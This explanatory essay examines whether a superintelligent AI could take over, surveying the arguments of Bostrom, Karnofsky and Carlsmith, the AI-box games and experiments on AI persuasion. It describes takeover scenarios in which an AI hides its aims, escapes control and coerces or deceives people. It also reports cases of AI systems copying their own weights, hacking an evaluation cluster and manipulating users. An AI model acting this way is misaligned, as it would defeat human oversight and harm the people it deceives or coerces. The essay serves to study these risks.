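# Could a superintelligent AI take over, and how long would it take?

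## What loss of control and takeover mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursuing their own goals gain control over what happens in the world, and people cannot stop them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on the risks of AI. Some researchers expect that a machine far better than people at planning, persuading and inventing could take power from them. Others reply that such a machine would depend on human workers for electricity and chips, which would give people the advantage. The two camps also disagree about timing, since software may improve much faster than anyone can build factories that need no workers.

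### What the machines are

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in Persuasion's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that developers assemble many computers and a lot of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts something like trillions of numbers, trillions of times, until the machine can carry on a conversation. The developers understand the procedure but not, in any detail, why the finished numbers work, so when a model misbehaves they cannot find and fix a faulty line of code as a programmer would with ordinary software.

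Weights are data, so they can be copied and moved between computers. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or run many copies at once. The largest models need many chips, which sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity and need cooling, repairs and occasional new hardware. People in the field call the chips and processing time together "compute".

Most accounts of takeover concern AI agents, which plan and act over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). With little or no human supervision, they can create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions can do little by itself.

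They also tend to concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* mentions his phrase alongside a recent one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on such systems. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that a cluster of AIs that together outthink all eight billion people would certainly count, so the word need not refer to a single machine. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about how close anyone is.

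The definition of superintelligence covers only thinking. A superintelligence might design a better robot than any living engineer could but have no factory to build it in. Much of the dispute over takeover is about how far better designs can make up for a lack of physical means. The definition of takeover doesn't require superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more limited systems can also be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

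### Losing control

Loss of control is a broader idea than takeover and means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Published definitions agree on this but differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about regaining that ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets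 a still lower bar, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A chatbot that kept surprising its makers might qualify under that wording, even if they could quickly switch it off.

This looseness matters in practice because the term is now in law. California lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says the field still lacks a common, clear definition. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, the playbook proposes grading cases by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" scores low on both counts. "Bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt. "Strict" loss of control, the only kind that comes close to takeover, does severe harm that people cannot interrupt.

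Loss of control can be active or passive. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions to systems that do not undermine control in this way. The systems may then decide too fast, or in too complex or opaque a way, for anyone to check them, or people may stop checking because they trust the results. The *International AI Safety Report* connects this to research on "automation bias", the habit of accepting what a machine recommends, and to competition, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like because its rivals already have.

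Someone might cause active loss of control deliberately. Out of malice, or a belief that superior machines should succeed humanity, they might instruct a system to resist interference and ignore all later orders. But most research, and most of the argument about takeover, deals with loss of control that nobody intended. Passive loss of control is still relevant to takeover. The 2026 edition lists what makes a deployment dangerous: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. People who delegate freely place AI systems in critical settings and give them these channels and permissions, so a system that later acted against them would start from a much better position.

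The claim that an AI could take over is much stronger than the claim that people could lose control of it. Losing control of software need not be a disaster. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, and the internet has not collapsed.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

The fullest recent definition of takeover comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave it at the start of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reported the lectures in *Driverless*, and the transcript is in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the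 shots" as humans now do on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He names Donald Trump as someone who might try, which implies that even a sitting president's command of that military would be useless after a takeover.

Under this definition, an AI has taken over only if it makes important decisions and people cannot remove it. A program that survived for years on hijacked servers might be impossible to remove, but it would not count as a takeover because it would decide nothing important. An AI adviser that a government obeyed on every question would not count either, as long as ministers could dismiss it and enforce the dismissal.

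Disempowerment means that people lose lasting influence over their own future, whether or not they survive. A takeover would disempower them by definition, but Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route that requires no attack, in which institutions gradually come to depend on AI systems until the dependence can't realistically be reversed. In their account, permanently disempowered people could still survive and even prosper materially.

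Extinction means that every human being is dead. Soares thinks this is the most likely result of building superintelligence. Christiano makes the weaker claim that many people might well die during a takeover, or soon after it if they could not keep their environment habitable. He adds that a takeover would be terrible even if they lived, because it would end human self-determination. Sienicki and Sienicki maintain that extinction needs a separate argument. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some of them might adapt to a catastrophe that destroyed most of civilisation, so evidence that AI could cause enormous harm is not nearly enough to show that it could kill everyone. Similarly, showing that AI systems could defeat governments does not show that they would leave no survivors.

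### Could it, would it, and when?

Whether AI could take over, whether it would try, and when any of this might happen are separate questions, but discussions often confuse them. Christiano covered the first two in lectures on separate evenings, first why AI might try and then why it might succeed. Before the lectures, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he told reporters that there might soon be systems against which humanity would struggle to prevail "if they wanted to escape human control". He was making a claim about the systems' ability, not about whether they would try.

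The 2026 edition of the safety report makes a similar division. Loss of control requires that AI systems have the necessary capabilities, that they have a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and that people have deployed them where they can do damage. Capability and deployment determine whether AI could take over, and propensity determines whether it would try. Evidence that it could is poor evidence that it would, and vice versa. In a laboratory study that the report describes, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. This is some evidence of its skill, but little evidence of what it would do unprompted in ordinary use. In the opposite case, an early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack him, but it had little ability to do so.

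The usual argument that an AI might try to take control begins with misalignment. A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, and ordinary training can produce one by accident. For example, researchers once rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure was harmless. The argument that misalignment could lead to a struggle for control rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being stopped. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates it with a machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee. The machine cannot fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, so it has an incentive to make switching it off difficult, even though nobody gave it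 the goal of surviving. In some mathematical models, most of the goals that a capable, goal-directed system might pick up from its training would favour behaviour that undermines control.

The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows how well this reasoning describes real AI systems. Some of the key models falsely treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely, and many rely on concepts, such as a system's "goals", that researchers do not yet understand well or cannot directly observe in a working system. Experiments have not settled the matter. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control only "weakly plausible" on that evidence, partly because the AI models may have been following patterns suggested by artificial prompts rather than pursuing anything. However, that label rates the quality of the evidence,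 not the probability of losing control, and the AI models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. A later incident is harder to dismiss. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation. According to Rob Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks this followed nearly the whole course of a takeover attempt, but without the ambition to take over completely or the view of humans as obstacles to overcome. Those are large omissions, and the motive for a takeover remains unproven. We can still assume that motive and ask what would follow, much as a bank tests its vault on the assumption that somebody wants to rob it.

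### Three different dates

Even assuming AI would want to take over, the question "When will AI take over?" is ambiguous. It may mean when AI systems become able to take over, when they do so, or when they no longer need people. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has a test for the third. She calls AI *self-sufficient* when the systems, together with their chips, robots, power plants and factories, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

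Capability has to come before takeover, though systems might have it for a long time and never act. Independence from people could come before or after either one. Suppose that by March 2040 a group of AI systems has the means to overpower every government, but it does not act until November. Within weeks, armies, banks and ministries follow the systems' instructions, and every attempt at resistance fails. People still run the power stations, deliver spare parts and replace dead chips, some for pay and some from fear. Robots take on the last of these jobs in 2049, so the systems become independent of people nine years after the takeover.

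For those nine years the AI systems would stop running if enough workers walked out. Whether the story is coherent depends on whether the workers could use that position. If they could organise a walkout and live through the blackout that followed, people could still stop the systems, and by Christiano's definition no takeover happened in 2040. If they could not, because the systems found the organisers first or because the blackout would kill the strikers' own families, the systems would depend on people without being answerable to them. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

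Cotra ties self-sufficiency more closely to extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would eventually stop running too, so any system that needs to keep running has a reason to wait, though it might miscalculate and act too early. AI systems could also become self-sufficient without a takeover. Cotra expects companies to automate chip-making and the rest of the supply chain for ordinary commercial reasons as soon as the technology allows, and people might still be in control when they finish.

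Forecasts that seem to clash may be about different events. Christiano speaks of a high risk of takeover within three years, and Cotra considers self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten. One person could consistently believe both. Similarly, proving that robots will not be running a chip factory by 2029 would rule out self-sufficient AI by that year. Ruling out takeover as well would require showing that the people running the factory could use their position to stop it.

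## Why greater intelligence is expected to bring power

People dominate the planet although many animals are stronger and faster, and the usual explanation is that people are better at planning, learning and working together. A machine that was better still at these things might stand to people roughly as people stand to other animals. Since the 1960s several writers have turned this loose comparison into explicit arguments. In its standard form the argument has five premises:

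1. People can build a superintelligent machine.
2. AI research is intellectual work, so the machine can improve its own design, and each improvement helps with the next strongly enough to produce a large, fast gain.
3. The improved machine could outdo the rest of civilisation at planning, persuasion, hacking, invention and making money.
4. No rival machine or alliance would catch up in time.
5. Anything with such a lead could overpower everyone else.

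If all five are true, the machine could take over, given a reason to.

### From Good to Bostrom

The first two premises come from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

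The explosion doesn't follow from the definition, because a machine that can improve its successor may improve it only slightly. Suppose the first redesign raises performance by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5, and so on. The redesigns could continue forever without adding more than 20 points in total. An explosion requires gains that grow from one round to the next, or rounds that get much shorter. Whether either happens depends on how hard AI research becomes as the easy discoveries run out.

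The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the remaining premises in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He identified six "superpowers" that would help a machine take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists them with their uses:

- *intelligence amplification*, for making itself more intelligent;
- *strategizing*, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
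- *social manipulation*, for winning support and escaping human control;
- *hacking*, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure;
- *technology research*, for creating weapons and means of surveillance;
- *economic productivity*, for earning money to spend on the rest.

Bostrom defined a machine as having one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at the task. Beating every individual hacker would not be enough, because the world's security engineers share tools and repair one another's mistakes. It is therefore almost true by definition that a machine with all six superpowers could win. Bostrom's more substantial claim is that a machine could acquire them, and he relied on Good's feedback to support it. A machine that was strong only in AI research could use that strength to give itself the other skills.

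His takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly able to help improve itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work, sets off an intelligence explosion and develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. In the third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative while it works out a robust long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes from human control. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the people who might oppose it. Because the AI hides until it expects to win, people in this scenario see few failed takeover attempts that they could learn from.

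By the final phase the machine has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a position that allows complete domination of the world. The paper finds the same idea in what it calls the "dominance doctrine", whose supporters worry more about rival states than about the machines. They expect the first country or company to automate AI research to pull away from its competitors, turn its lead into new weapons and defences, and become able to disarm any opponent easily. They assume that the operators will keep control of their systems. People who expect AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment largely accept the same forecast of AI progress but reject that assumption.

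Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. If every developer's systems doubled in ability every six months, a six-month lead would always mean systems twice as capable as a rival's. If they doubled every month, the same lead would mean systems 64 times as capable. A small lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if progress speeds up a great deal and the rival cannot close the gap by stealing the leader's weights.

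### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the argument does not depend on superintelligence. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says people can disagree endlessly about what a vastly superior mind could do. He is less uncertain that machines as capable as the most capable humans could take control if there were enough of them.

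He expects there to be enough because training a model takes far more computation than running it. He compares this with the cost to Microsoft of developing Windows and the cost to a customer of using it. After training a model, the developer still has access to the chips, and can use them to run copies. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Karnofsky's blog, puts numbers on this using a report by Cotra that estimated how much computation a human-level system would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation on a chip. Karnofsky assumes that training the first system able to do the same intellectual work as a person takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The calculation is then:

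10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 320 million years of work

The computation used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then quickly increase their number by earning money to rent more chips and researching how to run more copies on each chip.

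A tenfold error in either the training figure or the computing power needed to run each copy changes the estimated number of copies tenfold. The computing power per copy matters more, because the training figure is mainly a stand-in for how many chips the developer has, and once the model exists its copies can run on any suitable chips. The computing power each copy needs limits the number of copies wherever they run, and nobody can measure it until a human-level model exists. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Using the central estimate gives 32 million copies. If the model had to work through problems at such length that each copy needed a thousand times Karnofsky's figure, there would be about 320,000 copies, comparable to the staff of a very large company.

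The number of copies is also a poor guide to how much they would achieve. All 300 million would share the same blind spots, and adding workers does not speed up a job whose steps must happen in order. More importantly, the copies would have to be on the same side. Karnofsky explicitly asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Without that assumption, the copies might compete on behalf of different customers, and some would be guarding the others.

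Bostrom argued that a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated decision-maker with no opponents, could take over much of the reachable universe with no more than human intelligence. People have that intelligence, but they lack the coordination and they have opponents. An AI population with the same problems would lose much of its advantage.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, makes a longer argument whose premises readers can dispute one at a time. He assumes neither an intelligence explosion nor a single machine that dominates the world. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand with reasonable accuracy what they would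 gain by having power over people. He gives each premise a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a percentage) that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
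| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage or something comparable | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product matches the overall estimate of about 5% that Carlsmith published in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could justify higher probabilities for the first two premises, but the product would be only 9.9% even if both were certain. If the new estimate had the same structure, he must have raised his probability for at least one later premise.

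Premise 5 concerns the ability to take over. The first four are mostly about whether people will build dangerous systems and whether those systems will seek power, and the sixth is about how bad the result would be. In the original estimate, premise 5 cuts the risk from 14% to about 5%. Carlsmith therefore thought that people would more likely than not stop AI systems from disempowering humanity, even after those systems had done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power.

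Carlsmith had several reasons for doubting that power-seeking would succeed. People would be defending themselves with better tools than they have today, including AI systems that followed instructions. A machine might far outperform the best individual worker and still lose to the best organisations using the best technology. There are also many levels of ability between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and a real system might fall at any of them. Finally, a frightening AI failure might lead governments to ban whole classes of system, much as countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after a few prominent accidents, possibly by more than was sensible.

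He thought this last reason might not hold. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. Warnings about AI might also become scarcer as the danger grew, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would catch. A fall in incidents could therefore mean either that developers had made their systems safer or that the systems had become better at judging when to wait.

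### Apes, mice and elephants

Bostrom and Carlsmith both argue from a comparison between humans and other apes. Bostrom reasoned that slightly better mental abilities let people pass on culture better than other species, which made people dominant, and that much greater intelligence should therefore bring extreme power. In a common version of the argument, the fate of chimpanzees now depends on human decisions, mainly because people are cleverer.

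Carlsmith calls this comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, argues more generally that the large increase in brain size and complexity that came before humans had no such effect on power. Bostrom compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

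A defender of the analogy can reply that intelligence brings power in jumps. Elephants and chimpanzees cannot build up knowledge over many generations, so their extra intelligence gains them little. Our ancestors crossed the threshold where this became possible, and everything from farming to nuclear weapons followed. This explains the mice and the elephants, but it weakens the original inference. If one threshold accounts for human dominance, intelligence well above it might bring only modest further gains unless there is a second threshold, which nobody has shown. The history of apes is evidence that a small change in ability can have enormous consequences, but not that the next change will have them.

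Another difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and what to connect them to. That gives people an advantage chimpanzees lacked, provided they use it well.

### Culture and institutions

If passing on culture was the decisive step, intelligence may explain less of human power. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* adds that human abilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years, and that changes in intelligence don't explain this growth. On this view, human power comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, and a brilliant machine would be as helpless without them as a brilliant person would be.

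On knowledge, the objection supports the view that AI could become powerful. An AI system does not have to rediscover metallurgy, because its training data include much of what people have written about it. A surgeon needs many years to learn the job and can pass on the skill only by training somebody else for many more. Copying a model's weights takes only as long as transferring a file, and it gives a second machine everything the first one has learned. Another participant in the discussion concludes that if better transmission of culture made people powerful, then machines with more bandwidth, more storage and better retrieval could become very powerful too.

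Institutions are harder to copy. Soldiers obey a general because they recognise the general's authority, and a bank honours a payment because courts and customers agree about who owns the money. An AI system might understand every rule of an army or a bank and still have no rank in one or account at the other. It would have to persuade people to cooperate, replace somebody they already obey, or build enough force not to need their obedience. Any of these might be possible, but each needs its own argument that goes beyond the AI's superior knowledge.

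### Why clever people seldom rule

Presidents and dictators are rarely the cleverest people in their countries. Family, charm, ambition, loyal followers and luck often matter more than mathematical ability, and a brilliant physicist may be poor at persuading colleagues. In Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin describes a related doubt, that being smarter brings sharply declining returns because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to make a great plan.

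Bostrom answers that a supercomputer would be much further above us than Einstein was, but this helps only if we already accept that a large enough gap in intelligence brings power. A more convincing answer is that Einstein was one man, who could not hold 10,000 jobs at once, work for years without sleep, or place a copy of himself in every ministry. Organisations hold most of the power in the world, and many AI copies working together would be more like an organisation than a lone genius. Carlsmith suggests that such copies might share information and coordinate much more effectively than human groups do.

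Superintelligent AIs might also think faster than people. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas modern computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second. Signals travel through the brain at up to a few hundred metres a second, and through optical links at about 300 million metres a second. These component speeds don't necessarily mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person, because it might need far more steps to reach the same conclusion. But a computer could also be much larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull.

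The objection therefore works well against the idea of a mastermind who outwits the world, but is much weaker against a large, fast and coordinated workforce. Some of the doubt about planning still applies, since a million copies cannot predict an election decided by a chance event, and running more of them does not make a hostile public trust them. Speed also helps less where the work depends on slow physical experiments, which matters most for new technology.

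### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to reasoning about "intelligence" at all. It separates capability, or what a system can do, from power, or the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power to tools and technology, because human biology has hardly changed since prehistoric times. They see AI as one more technology that can increase human power, and think more capable AI systems gain power of their own only if they obtain the means to act.

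*AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. But it argues that tests and exams are poor guides to a system's effect on the economy, and it predicts that people will adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Carlsmith cites Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers" to make the compatible point that the success of a bid for power depends on the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. Sienicki and Sienicki list access, autonomy and persistence alongside capability among the conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system.

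In the reading group's discussion, one participant imagined a trading system so good that it gathered trillions of dollars and gave its owners, or itself, dangerous influence. Another replied that the world would shut down electronic trading and make buyers turn up in person to sign papers. Skill at trading is a capability, but the wealth it produces is power only while other people honour it. That response would work only if people noticed the danger and agreed to act. They would be slower to do so if the money were spread across thousands of accounts whose owners were all getting richer.

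The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people tend to give capable systems power because those systems are useful. Carlsmith illustrates this with imaginary chimpanzees that are brilliant at designing vaccines, inventing clean energy and planning military campaigns, but would seize power in some circumstances. Even if their keepers contained them well at first, somebody would want their help to stop a pandemic, win a Senate race or make a billion dollars. People who refused that help would lose elections, markets and wars to people who accepted it. Over time the chimpanzees would gain more ways to affect the world and more chances to use them for their own purposes.

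Capability is not the same as power, but competition keeps leading people to give capable AI systems more power. Those who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that people would hand over this power gradually, through permissions and contracts they could later cancel. Whether people could still cancel them would depend on how many human allies, computers and weapons the systems had gained by then.

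## Gaining power by persuading, hiring and coercing people

An AI system without a robot body can still act in the physical world if people act for it. When a technician plugs in a cable at its request, or an official signs an order it drafted, the system is using that person's labour or authority. It first has to reach someone useful and get them to agree. That person then has to follow through, be able to act without a colleague's approval, and not report the request before it matters. Research on this route deals mostly with getting people to agree, and the best-known early example was a game.

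### The AI-box experiments

In the early 2000s, some people who expected machines to surpass humans thought they could contain such a machine by keeping it on sealed hardware and letting it communicate only by text with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the machine would persuade someone to let it out. When others insisted that they could always refuse, he offered to play the machine and try to persuade them.

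Yudkowsky played the AI and talked with a "gatekeeper" in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand never to release the AI. Yudkowsky promised to pay Nathan Russell $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean $20 that July if they didn't let him out, but both did. He then wrote down rules for future games. The AI player could not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release won by a trick did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, and alone decided whether to release the AI. Neither player could reveal what they had said unless both agreed. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a secondary account, Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him up to $5,000 to convince them. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped playing.

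Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read a winning argument could say that it would never have worked on them. That is a fair point about hindsight, but secrecy means outsiders can't check whether he kept to his own rules, or whether the argument would move a real guard, who might go to prison for giving in, or only a player with $20 at stake. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have since repeated the game with mixed results, though nobody knows how many games went unreported. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* reports that the guard gave in, *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* reports that the AI player failed to get out, and *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports two wins.

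If the players told the truth, two hours of talk is sometimes enough for even a human opponent to change the mind of someone who had firmly decided to refuse. But as a commenter on one of the lost games pointed out, a real gatekeeper could sleep on the decision and ask colleagues, and the rules forbid both. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince a committee, but said he did not have time to run it.

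### What each method needs

Persuading someone is only one way to get their help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), distinguishes several kinds of influence. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine. Manipulation bypasses the listener's ability to reason, and deception is the form of manipulation that deliberately creates false beliefs. Coercion removes a person's options without changing their beliefs.

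Honest persuasion requires a case that stands up to scrutiny. An AI system could hardly make an honest case to most people for overthrowing their government, but it might make a very good one for letting it manage a hospital's supplies. Deception requires a story that the target cannot or does not check, and one phone call to the right office may expose the lie.

An AI with money and a way to transfer it could pay people to run errands, and they would not need to believe anything about their employer. Bribing an insider is harder, since an engineer who opens a locked system risks prison and has to trust that the money will come. Blackmail requires a damaging secret, a believable threat and a victim who fears exposure more than the consequences of obeying. It also makes an enemy of the victim, who then has a strong reason to go to the police.

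Emotional attachment takes longer to build, but it may survive the discovery of a lie, and someone who cares about an AI system might offer help it never asked for. A player who has won the AI-box game twice advises gatekeepers to resist all sympathy for the AI and never to play against a friend.

### How well AI systems change opinions

Experiments on persuasion have become much larger since the AI-box games. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In an average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. For the best combination of model, training and instructions, the estimate was 15.9 points,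 and 26.5 among people who initially opposed the policy.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to the model's persuasiveness, and ten times as much training computation added about 1.6. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasiveness, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

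Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later used a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written in their place.

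| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a public tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the lead seems to come from how much the AI systems wrote. They produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters vanished. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

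So the experiments show no sign of an argument that nobody can resist. A guard who accepted only short messages and took time over each might remove much of the AI systems' measured advantage. Even under those conditions, the systems matched some of the best debaters in the world. Future systems may find methods that these did not, but extra training computation brought only a small gain, which gives no particular reason to expect a sudden jump.

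After a persuasive conversation, people's opinions drift back toward what they were. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An AI system would probably have to keep talking to people to keep their support. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but it is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

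### From opinions to actions

An AI that relies on human helpers needs them to act as well as agree. In the last of the four experiments, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

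In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective approach for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

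That last result matters more for takeover than the headline figures, because an AI system looking for helpers might do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents. Sympathisers would only need to share some narrow aim with the system, such as ruining a rival company or bringing down a government they hate, even if they don't want machines to replace humanity.

There is less evidence about persuading people to make harmful choices than about getting them to sign a petition, which takes a minute, or give away a bonus, which costs them at most a pound. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it advise people in Britain, the United States and India about public policy, investments or food supplements. The 10,101 participants included a comparison group that read information cards slanted in the same way. In the investment task, people who talked to the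 model were more likely to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the health task, the model changed some preferences but had no significant effect on what people did. When instructed to manipulate, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its policy messages, up from 8.8%, but using more of these tactics did not reliably make it more successful.

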